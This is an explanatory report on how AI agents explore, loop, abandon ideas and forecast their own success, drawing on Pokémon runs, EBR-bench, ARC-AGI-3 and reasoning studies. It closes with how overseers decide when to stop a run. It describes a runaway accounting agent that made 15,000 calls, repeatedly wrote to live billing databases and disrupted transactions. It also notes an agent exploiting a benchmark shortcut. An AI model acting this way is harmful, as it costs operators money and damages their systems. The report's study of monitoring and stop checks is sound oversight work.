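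Karim and Keon got better results by giving the agents a list of untried candidates, which made all three models re-test less. On one of the proteins, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign without the list. With it, they closed most of the gap to the simple strategy. Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run out of new candidates worth trying.

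Two of the other studies fit this explanation. Park and colleagues gave agents a summary that included the unvisited cells within reach and the tasks they could now complete. The summary used only observations the agents had already received, yet GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. JafariRaviz and colleagues periodically replaced the log with a summary that showed the unexplored gaps in the range, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on the curve rose from 0.33 to as much as 0.62.

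These summaries also listed what the agents had already done, and the studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the blocker's failure to help Qwen3-8B, since a refusal rules out an action without suggesting an alternative. On a real task nobody has a complete list of untried options, but an observer can ask an agent that keeps repeating itself to list a few and see whether it then tries them.

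## Language models playing long games

Most of the agents in the previous section took fewer than a hundred steps on a task. Language models playing Pokémon on public livestreams have taken more than 200,000. David Hershey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that the project began as a way to see how Claude handles very long tasks.

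In *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy game from the 1990s, the player walks between towns, trains creatures for battle, wins eight badges, and then crosses a cave called Victory Road to face the champions. The game is so well known that viewers could tell how far a run had got and what the model had to do next. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, writes its reasoning and chooses which buttons to press. The software that connects the model to the game, called a harness, determines what the model can see, which tools it has and how it keeps notes.

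### 69 hours around Mt. Moon

Early in the game, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get out of it on one attempt and spent 69 hours in the area on the next. At roughly 250 actions an hour, that is between 17,000 and 20,000 actions each time.

Claude kept trying to talk to opponents it had already beaten, followed solid walls looking for exits, and took a short dead end instead of the longer way out. It wrote in its notes that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no passage through a wall to the east, but it tried the wall again whenever it came to it. It also tended to return to the places its notes mentioned most often.

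On the second attempt, Claude made things worse by wrongly assuming that it could reach the next city without crossing the mountain. The way there is along Route 4, and the game uses that name for the road on both sides of the mountain. Whenever Claude strayed into the cave and made good progress towards the exit, it deliberately lost a battle so that the game would send it back outside.

One viewer put the chance that Claude would ever question this assumption at practically zero. On the previous attempt, its notes had filled up with falsehoods about how to continue, and the people running the stream had eventually reset the game. This time, the harness included a second instance of Claude that occasionally reviewed the first one's play. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a comparison from April 2025, explains that this critic had a prompt designed to get the main model out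 of common failures. The critic recognised the loop, and Claude then crossed Mt. Moon and reached the city. The viewers had judged Claude's own behaviour fairly accurately, but they hadn't allowed for outside help. That help also came late, and if the critic was reviewing Claude's play throughout, it failed to break the loop for most of the 69 hours.

### Why Gemini's second run took half as long

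In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, which is almost identical to *Red*. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, had built the harness and ran the stream. Google's Gemini team (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, report that the first run took 813 hours and the second 406.5. It is tempting to conclude that half of the first run was wasted, but several other things had changed:

| | First run | Second run |
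|---|---|---|
| Harness | Zhang changed it during the run | Fixed |
| Model | March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | May version |
| Prompt | Changed during the run | Told the model to play as a complete newcomer |

The new prompt may have reduced how often the model made things up. The harness also mattered. In April 2025, Gemini was struggling with a maze in a building called the Rocket Hideout. Zhang added a pathfinder, a separate instance of Gemini with instructions for planning routes, and Gemini then solved the maze. An observer who tracked only the milestones would have seen the agent suddenly improve, but not that the improvement was partly the developer's work.

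Comparisons between different companies' models have the same problem. At one point, Gemini had progressed nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third of the actions (68,000 against 215,000). But Gemini's harness gave it a text map of the areas it had explored, and Claude had no such map. Zhang asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

The Gemini team also noticed that when the model's log grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Agents in the previous section repeated themselves more when software cut their logs short, but the Gemini observation suggests that keeping the whole log may not prevent repetition on a very long task.

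### Where later Claude models got stuck

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. The most detailed accounts of earlier models are *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* and *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, written by two people who followed the stream closely.

| Model | Where it got stuck | Steps spent there | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Outside a gym | about 8,000 | It left, came back over 13,000 steps later, and quickly found the way in |
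| Opus 4.5 | Silph Co., an office tower | just over 50,000 | It picked up a key it had been ignoring |
| Opus 4.5 | Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | It found the key, apparently by luck |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | months of play | It never got through |

At the gym, Opus 4.5 circled the building repeatedly, looking for a gap in the wall and trying to cut through the roof, when it should have cut down a nearby tree. In Silph Co., it kept searching the same floors for weeks because it treated items on the ground as worthless, and the key it needed was one of them.

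Victory Road requires the player to push boulders onto switches. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck there, and two viewers blame the models' vision. A third viewer disagrees, recalling that Opus 4.6 noticed the switch as an odd-looking tile but often dismissed it as decoration. Opus 4.7 could see the switches and solved the puzzles.

Opus 4.7 also had some luck. Earlier Claude models had used a move called Dig to escape from caves when they were confused, which reset the puzzles. Opus 4.7 threw away the item that teaches Dig. Its harness was also different. It had tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and it let the model queue more button presses in one step. Its step counts are therefore hard to compare with those of earlier models, and nobody knows how those models would have done with the new harness.

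Opus 4.7 was quicker to give up on things that weren't working. This helped when it was choosing between approaches to a puzzle, but it also abandoned caves it could have finished and wasted steps travelling back and forth. It once left a dark tunnel to fetch an ability to light it, which it didn't need because the harness already marked where it could walk. Leaving had helped Opus 4.5 at the gym, so a change of activity isn't a good or bad sign in itself.

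In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids.

### Three measures of progress

An overseer could have judged these runs by milestones per thousand actions, the number of new places the agent reached, or whether its notes were becoming more accurate. The viewers' accounts are detailed enough for a rough comparison.

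The milestone rate would have led to a false stop most easily. Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps for everything before Silph Co. Suppose an overseer had allowed it the same number again to reach the next milestone, a minimum rate of 0.034 milestones per thousand steps. The overseer would have ended the run with more than 20,000 steps still to go in Silph Co. The agent got out and went on to win all eight badges. (It never finished the game, because the stream switched to Opus 4.6, so this counts as a false stop only if the badges were worth having.)

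An agent can also reach a milestone with necessary work left undone. Opus 4.5 got through an area called the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps, but left behind an item it needed to move the boulders in Victory Road and had to go back for it much later. The order of milestones also isn't fixed, so an agent that works on several at once can seem stuck and then complete them all within a short time.

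Counting new places would have given the same warning at the gym and in Silph Co., where Opus 4.5 kept revisiting the same places. But it would not have registered some useful exploration. Opus 4.6 solved its first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder to every possible position. It reached no new places, but each failed position ruled out a possible solution. Counting boulder positions as places would register this work, but later puzzles have far more positions, so the count could keep rising for a very long time without a solution.

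Notes are harder to score, but they can show why an agent is stuck. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had earned three badges. Better notes may have helped Opus play better, or a better model may both play better and write better notes. Counting notes would have been misleading, since the weaker player wrote more.

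The wording of a note doesn't show whether it is true or whether the agent will use it. Opus 4.6 recorded that a wall was confirmed solid along its whole length, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made a similar note at Mt. Moon. An observer can check whether the agent then stops trying the wall. Agents can also lose useful notes. According to one viewer, Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped it with later puzzles, but it then deleted the note while tidying its files.

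False notes can keep an agent stuck for a long time. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze describes a small model that wrote a note saying all movement had failed. It relied on this note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. After that, qingze told models to treat their notes as guesses and retest them.

But treating bad notes as a reason to stop would have led to false stops too. In Cinnabar Mansion, Opus 4.5 kept making mistakes in its notes about which switches opened which barriers, and it still found the key. None of the three measures clearly separates the mansion, which Opus 4.5 eventually got through, from Victory Road, where Opus 4.6 remained stuck.

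If Opus 4.5 found the key by luck, most of its 112,000 steps in the mansion were flailing, even though they ended in success, because it could have had the same luck at any time. At the 3.7 cents per turn that qingze paid for a run with Fable 5, that many steps would cost about $4,100. A livestream can keep running until the model gets lucky, but someone paying for a result might reasonably have stopped the run earlier, even though that would by definition have been a false stop.

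Milestones in a famous game are also a weak measure of exploration, because an agent that remembers the game can reach them quickly without exploring much. qingze's run with Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns and cost $65.40. But 141 turns before the model received a parcel to deliver, its notes already described where to go, whom to talk to and what to collect, even though its prompt included an instruction not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

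### Eight practice games

EBR-bench avoids much of this problem by using an obscure board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the benchmark's rules. An agent plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. It is told that only the last two games count, so it can use the first eight to experiment. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two games. The agent's log is far too long to keep in full, so it has to write down whatever it may need later.

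A high score doesn't prove that the practice helped, because a strong model might play well from the start. Epoch AI therefore also runs the same model with only two games and tells it to score as high as possible immediately:

learning score = best of the last two games after eight practice games − best of two games without practice

Suppose an agent scores 9 and 12 after practising, and 8 and 10 in a separate run without practice. Its learning score is 12 − 10 = 2 objectives. Scores in the eight practice games don't affect the learning score, so an agent loses nothing by trying a strategy that fails in them.

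When outside auditors reviewed the benchmark in July 2026, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, leading models have scored above the median human on average, and occasionally as high as the best humans. The top human score is all 21 objectives. Only 13 people completed the human study, and some of them already knew the game.

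Agents still used their practice poorly in some ways. The auditors found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI saw models repeat the same strategies in practice games, even though those games didn't count. It added a version in which up to four agents explore at the same time. Giving agents 16 practice games instead of eight made little difference.

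Exploration can also turn up a shortcut. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it worked out how to exploit one card that let it avoid much of the game's planning. Finding this trick was a success by the definition of productive exploration. The best human player had used the card too, and Epoch AI accepts that using it was legitimate. But Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning than the discovery of a single trick.

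The learning score, like a delayed test for students, is available only after the practice games. It also compares separate runs, so it measures the combined value of all eight practice games and can't identify which ones were useful.

### A price on every action

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) takes the opposite approach and counts exploration against the agent. It is a set of small games played on a grid of coloured cells, each with at least six levels. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. The designers let a program press buttons at random for up to a million steps to check that it couldn't pass any level after the first by luck. Finishing a later level is therefore a more trustworthy milestone than finding the key in Cinnabar Mansion.

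The official scoring, as *VISTA* (2026) sets it out, compares the agent with people playing for the first time:

level score = min(1.15, (median human actions / agent's actions)²)

An agent that needs 80 actions where the median person needed 40 scores 0.25 on that level, because the ratio of human to agent actions is squared. Unfinished levels score zero. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that unguided exploration therefore reduces the score quadratically. The human count also includes exploration, though, so on a finished level an agent loses points only if it uses more actions than the median person did.

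The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The game score is the weighted average, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. These are the results for some imaginary agents in a game with six levels:

| Agent | Game score |
|---|---|
| Matches people on the first three levels, then gets stuck | 28.6% |
| Finishes all six, with twice as many actions as people | 25.0% |
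| Uses ten times as many actions on the first level, then matches people | 95.3% |
| Matches people until the last level, then uses ten times as many actions | 71.7% |

The first agent never finished the game, but it scores higher than the second. The third loses less than five points for a very long search on the first level. So the rules allow thorough exploration early on, as long as what the agent learns helps it later.

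The best models scored below 1% on the benchmark in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models.

The harness also affects these scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two settings in OpenAI's software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3%, compared with 7.8% on the official leaderboard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the same amount of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 98.6% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of harness.

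In the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that leading models usually finish about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works, although it had expected even successful models to need far more exploration. An agent that has used several times as many actions as people needed on a level has therefore probably not understood the rules yet, though it still may. An observer can use this sign during a run, but only on a task that people have already completed.

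Counting actions also leaves out the reasoning between them, which can be expensive. The Astra run that scored 98.6% cost about $17,000, while people in ARC Prize's tests received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

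## Models judging whether to carry on

A language model often switches approaches in the reasoning it writes between actions, and each switch amounts to a judgement that the old approach wasn't worth continuing. A model can also judge the whole task, by giving up or by stating its chance of success when asked. People's warmth ratings, which record how close they feel to a solution, poorly predicted a coming insight, and models' judgements need to be tested separately.

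### Dropping a good idea too soon

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call it "underthinking" when a model abandons a promising line of reasoning before following it through. They studied models with visible reasoning, mainly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on hard math and science questions. To split each answer into thoughts, they collected phrases that often mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Another language model then searched the answers for these phrases and decided whether each one marked a real change or was only a habit of style.

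On average, wrong answers were 225% longer than correct ones and contained 418% more switches. That is about 1.6 times as many switches per token, so the extra length explains only part of the increase.

Splitting text this way is error-prone. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models sort DeepSeek-R1's sentences into phases based on Schoenfeld's. The best model agreed with human labels on 68% of the sentences, and 81% in a smaller test set.

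Wang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models were abandoning good ideas or simply didn't understand the problem. They gave two further models the question, a single thought and the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. If either was fully confident that it could, the thought counted as promising. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one promising thought. The underthinking score measures how early it came:

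underthinking score = average over wrong answers of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first promising thought / all tokens)

In one wrong answer of 7,681 tokens, the first promising thought ended after 411 tokens, but the model moved on to other ideas. The answer scores 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.95. An answer without a promising thought scores zero.

An observer can't calculate this score during a run, because it requires the correct answer. The two judges also made mistakes, wrongly passing 18% of the bad thoughts in a test where the outcomes were known. If such mistakes were independent, an answer with six thoughts, all bad, would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that passed, and an answer with ten would have an 87% chance. Mistakes about the same problem probably aren't independent, which would lower these figures, but some answers contained 25 or more thoughts, which would raise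 them. The reported 70% is therefore weak evidence that the models usually had a good idea and dropped it.

### Hard problems produce more switching

A high number of switches may simply mean that the problem is hard. Wang and colleagues found that every model they tested produced more thoughts on harder problems. In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that thoughts shorter than 100 tokens became more common as difficulty rose.

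Difficulty alone could make wrong answers contain more switches than correct ones. Suppose a model switches twice on every easy problem and ten times on every hard one, and switching doesn't affect whether it succeeds. It solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 30 of 100 hard ones. Its correct answers then average four switches and its wrong answers nine.

A fairer comparison uses several answers to the same question, so that difficulty can't explain the result. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that in 72% of cases where a model had produced both correct and incorrect answers, the longer ones were more often wrong. But this figure measures length, not switching, and long reasoning may be a result of failure rather than its cause, since a model may continue longer when it hasn't found a solution.

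Schoenfeld's mathematician followed more false leads than the students who stuck to one idea. An observer can't judge a switch to a new idea without knowing whether the abandoned one deserved more time.

### Do models improve when they switch less?

If premature switching causes failures, preventing it should help. Wang and colleagues cut the odds of words like "alternatively" to about a twentieth of their usual value during the first 600 tokens of each thought. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, this raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy from 38.3% to 44.1%. The same change cut DeepSeek-R1's switching words from 13.8 to 5.7 per answer, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. For DeepSeek-R1, switching seems to be mostly a symptom of difficulty, as looping was for Qwen3-8B.

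The penalty discourages good and bad switches alike. *SmartSwitch* tries to prevent only the bad ones:

1. It watches for phrases that signal a switch.
2. A separate model, trained to score steps of reasoning, rates the thought that the model is about to leave.
3. If the rating is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch and inserts a prompt to explore the idea further. Otherwise, the model carries on with its new idea.

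The published gains are large on competition problems. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, and QwQ-32B's rose from 79.5% to 86.7%. On a larger set of 500 problems, five models gained between 0.6 and 2.0 percentage points. The larger gains are uncertain because the AIME scores may come from single attempts, although the paper describes its scores as averages over 32 attempts. All ten AIME scores with the method correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for averages.

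Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, train the model itself to be more selective about when it switches thoughts. They split its answers into thoughts, using both switching phrases and points where the model is unusually uncertain about its next words. The model then continues from each thought with words like "wait" and "however" suppressed. If it reaches the correct answer, the thought was worth finishing, and they train the model to prefer this continuation to its original switch. This is a more direct test than asking a judge, because it shows that the model could have solved the problem from that point.

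Peng and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of suppression on three sets of math problems and one set of programming problems. The table shows the changes in average accuracy (in percentage points) and in the number of tokens.

| Model | Always suppress words like "wait" | Penalise switching early in each thought | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −2.98, 42% fewer | +0.50, 1% fewer | +1.85, 30% fewer |
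| Qwen3-8B | +0.87, 22% fewer | +1.75, 1% fewer | +4.00, 34% fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −3.85, 26% fewer | +1.20, no change | +2.30, 19% fewer |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.80, 18% fewer | +0.05, 1% more | +2.93, 20% fewer |

Always suppressing these words saved tokens but made two of the four models less accurate. SteadyThought made all four more accurate and shortened their reasoning by a fifth to a third.

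The training examples include only thoughts that were worth finishing, so the model might have learned never to abandon a thought. Peng and colleagues checked this by making two models continue from a wrong first thought. After training, the smallest model recovered and solved the problem 20.3% of the time, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B did so 26.6% of the time, up from 23.5%. Training can therefore discourage wasteful switching without preventing a model from abandoning a wrong thought, but the method requires training problems with known answers.

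### Carrying on with a hopeless question

A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep reasoning about a question it can't solve. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of this in four open models. They call a question unsolvable if the model doesn't solve it in their experiment, so another model might well solve it.

One sign is the wording. The researchers listed expressions of confidence ("exactly", "no mistake") and of uncertainty ("wait", "I'm stuck") for each model, keeping those that best predicted whether its answers were correct. They then divided the reasoning into 50 stages and compared how common the two kinds of expression were in each. A question counts as unsolvable if

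share of stages so far in which uncertain expressions are more common > threshold

After the model has read the question but before it has written anything, a simple classifier can also use the model's internal activations to predict whether it will succeed. On a mixture of mathematics benchmarks, with equal numbers of solved and unsolved questions, the classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time.

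Those figures partly reflect the mixture of benchmarks. If one benchmark is much harder than another, a classifier can do well by recognising which one a question comes from. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on school-level word problems alone, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 89%. On a very hard exam, its accuracy was between 89% and 96%. They acknowledge that the classifier may partly detect how difficult a question is in general, rather than what a particular model can do.

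To test early stopping, they ended the reasoning on questions that looked unsolvable and had the model give a short outline of a possible approach. These are the results with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer:

| Model | Tokens saved on failed questions, using wording | Tokens saved, using activations | Accuracy lost, using wording | Accuracy lost, using activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 62.7% | 17.4% | 0 points | 0.9 points |
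| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 37.7% | 69.7% | 2.3 points | 3.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.4% | 86.2% | 0 points | 0.9 points |
| QwQ-32B | 55.4% | 93.6% | 0 points | 0 points |

In the worst case, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.8%, so false stops eliminated about one in 25 correct answers. The savings cover only questions the models got wrong, so the overall saving is smaller. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on each of 75 questions it solves and 4,000 on each of 25 it doesn't. Saving 70% on the failed questions reduces the total by only 28%. If the model also loses three correct answers, tokens per correct answer fall by a quarter.

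An outside observer can use a model's wording more easily than its activations. For GPT-oss-20B, the wording signal was already strong after 2% of the reasoning, but an observer can't tell during a run when that point has been reached, because the total length isn't yet known. The method also assumes that the written reasoning reveals the model's doubts. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) finds that models fail on tasks beyond their ability mainly through specious reasoning, which sounds plausible and may contain few signs of trouble.

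Zhang and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to admit when a problem was too hard, but the models hardly ever did. In another test, GPT-oss-20B had to say whether its own answers were correct. It rejected 46% of its wrong answers, but also 57% of its right ones.

### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Coding agents usually work for much longer than a model answering a mathematics question, so a good forecast could save more. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, either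 normally or with instructions to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

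Almost all the forecasts were far too high. They fell during the work in both successful and failing runs, so the decline doesn't show that the models were recognising failure. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other, and Claude Opus 4.5's forecast fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded. An overseer who stopped a run whenever the forecast dropped sharply would have stopped successful and failing runs about equally often.

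The forecasts were also poor at ranking the tasks. Their AUC, the measure used for the student detectors, was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the task and between 0.51 and 0.58 in the normal review afterwards. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. With only 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues can't be sure that the earlier forecasts were better, but seeing the patch didn't help much. They think a plausible patch may distract the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one task, the agent that had seen only the code gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of a browser setting. The agent that saw the patch gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

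Looking for bugs brought the forecasts closer to the truth. With GPT-5.2 Codex, however, it lowered them by 12 points for failing patches and 11 points for working ones, so it barely helped tell them apart. Someone who knew the agent's usual success rate could have made the same correction by scaling every forecast down. A forecast is well calibrated if tasks with a 35% forecast succeed 35% of the time. An agent that always forecast 35% could be well calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't help an overseer decide which runs to stop. With the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts more for failing patches than for working ones, though these differences could be due to chance.

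The three models are about a year old, and newer ones may forecast better. The forecasting agents also had no special training, so the experiment did not test whether models could learn to forecast well.

### Foresight, difficulty and step count

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better forecasts in text games. After each action, the agent gives a number *c* between 0 and 1 for the chance that its current attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, *Y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and each forecast earns a reward:

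reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

If the true chance of success is 30%, an agent that forecasts 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while an agent that forecasts 0.8 scores 0.54. Forecasting the true chance maximizes the average score.

A forecast can be higher in successful attempts because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the forecast comes from an early step. The step matters because an attempt ends when it succeeds, while a failing one often continues to the step limit, so late steps come mostly from failed attempts.

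When failing attempts run longer than successful ones, an agent's forecasts of success can get a high AUC just by falling at every step. Suppose every successful attempt takes 10 steps and every failing one takes 50, and the agent starts with a high forecast and lowers it a little at each step, whatever happens. A random step from a successful attempt will then have a higher forecast than a random step from a failing one about 90% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.90. In recorded runs of ALFWorld, a game about household chores, Hathidara found that step number and output length alone gave an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.681 for the trained agent's forecasts.

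To remove the effect of step count, Hathidara looks only at the first three steps, where step number alone does no better than chance. To separate difficulty from foresight, the study also compares average forecasts for different tasks, and then successful and failing attempts at the same task. These are the AUCs in ALFWorld for the untrained agent and for four versions of the training:

| What the forecasts have to distinguish | Untrained | Trained |
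|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt from any failing one | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Easier tasks from harder ones | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Successful and failing attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

All four versions improved the overall figure. The gain came mainly from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, and it appeared as early as the first forecast, before the agent had received any feedback. None of the versions clearly improved at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, even when forecasts from the same step of different attempts were compared. But only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

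TextWorld, another text game, was a partial exception. There, training raised the AUC for attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when Hathidara counted all the steps.

Calibration improved much more, largely because the agent's forecasts of success fell overall. The average forecast dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of all steps that belonged to successful attempts. The forecasts also became somewhat better at picking out steps from successful attempts. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

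An overseer needs to know which of these abilities a forecast reflects. If the task is beyond the agent, a new attempt will probably fail too, and a stronger agent or a person should take over. If only the current attempt is going badly, restarting makes sense. In ALFWorld, the training helped the agent recognise hopeless tasks but did not clearly help it decide when to restart.

### Confidence that models don't act on

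Even when a model's confidence is informative, the model may not use it. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models how confident they were before and after answering a question. More confident answers were more often correct, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when they were unsure. Huang, Xia and colleagues, in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, describe a related problem, in which the usual ways of generating text prevent models from stopping in time.

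Cao and colleagues wrote software that acts on the confidence ratings. It first learns from 100 separate questions how a model's ratings relate to its accuracy. If an answer seems too likely to be wrong, the model tries again, up to four attempts in all. Each time, the software shows the model its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a final step chooses one of the answers.

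On 1,859 questions, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. The average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78, which works out to about $5.70 for each extra correct answer. Always making four attempts and letting a model choose the final answer reached 53.7% and cost about $21 for each extra correct answer.

The benefit depended on how confident the model was after its first attempt:

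| Confidence after the first attempt | Accuracy of the first attempt | Accuracy with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
| High | 67% | 64% |

It is less clear how much of the gain came from using confidence to decide when to retry. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the software reached 47.0%, while retrying at random with the same average number of attempts reached 45.7%. That difference could easily be due to chance.

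Not every model's ratings are good enough for this. Cao and colleagues checked whether the ratings ranked answers correctly and matched the real success rates. Of the nine models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every check. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings ranked its answers well but were far from its real success rates, an error the software could largely correct. The ratings Gemma 4 gave before answering ranked questions barely better than chance, and rescaling can't fix that.

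Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had the same limitation as the forecasts of Hathidara's agent. It varied more than five times as much between questions as between attempts at the same question, so it helped to identify questions that needed another attempt but not to choose the best answer. Cao and colleagues therefore hide the ratings from the final step, which has to compare the reasoning and the answers. On 100 questions, taking the answer with the highest confidence from four attempts gave 44% accuracy, the same as a single attempt.

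## When an overseer should wait, ask or stop

An accounting agent at a global financial-services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges after getting stuck on a record with a corrupted value. Its job was to reconcile anomalies in the ledger, and it had direct read and write access to the company's billing databases. When the tool it used to format the record failed, the agent repeatedly tried to correct the record. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, reports that it made more than 15,000 expensive software calls in under an hour and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, and Pogorelec (2026) also reports the cost in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

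Few runs are this clear. Most of the signs in the earlier sections are too weak to predict reliably whether a run will succeed, but an overseer still has to decide whether to wait, ask or stop.

### A cap, a duplicate check and a progress check

A hard cap ends a run after a set number of calls or a set amount of time or money. The accounting agent made at least 250 calls a minute, at about $3.30 each. A cap of 300 calls would have stopped it in little more than a minute, after it had spent about $1,000. A cap works without any understanding of what the agent is doing, so it would also stop a productive agent that needed 301 calls. Whoever sets the cap has to know how much work a normal task takes.

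A duplicate check flags a call that returns the same result as before. It would have caught the accounting agent within seconds if the agent kept making the same call, but it would have missed all 15,000 attempts if each was a slightly different correction.

A progress check could have counted the records the agent reconciled and alerted someone after 100 calls without a new one. The alert would have come after about 24 seconds, whether or not the calls differed. Such a check can also interrupt a productive agent, which may go a long time without visible progress. But ledger records are largely separate, so an agent stuck on one can move on to the next. An unnecessary interruption therefore loses little work, though it would lose much more in the middle of a proof.

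None of these checks would have prevented the first bad write to a live database. Churchill recommends giving an agent working on such a database permission only to propose changes, which a person or a second check then applies.

Spending alerts are too slow for this kind of failure. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. At more than $800 a minute, an alert based on the log might have arrived after five minutes and $4,200 of spending, while one based on the bill would have arrived after the whole $50,000 had been spent. To limit the loss reliably, the software has to check the remaining budget before each call.

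### When nothing in the code ends the run

Most agents run on frameworks, software libraries that handle the cycle of calling a model, using tools and returning the results. The common frameworks let developers limit the number of steps, but Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that agents can still run indefinitely if developers leave the limit out, set it badly, or put it around a part of the program that doesn't contain the repetition.

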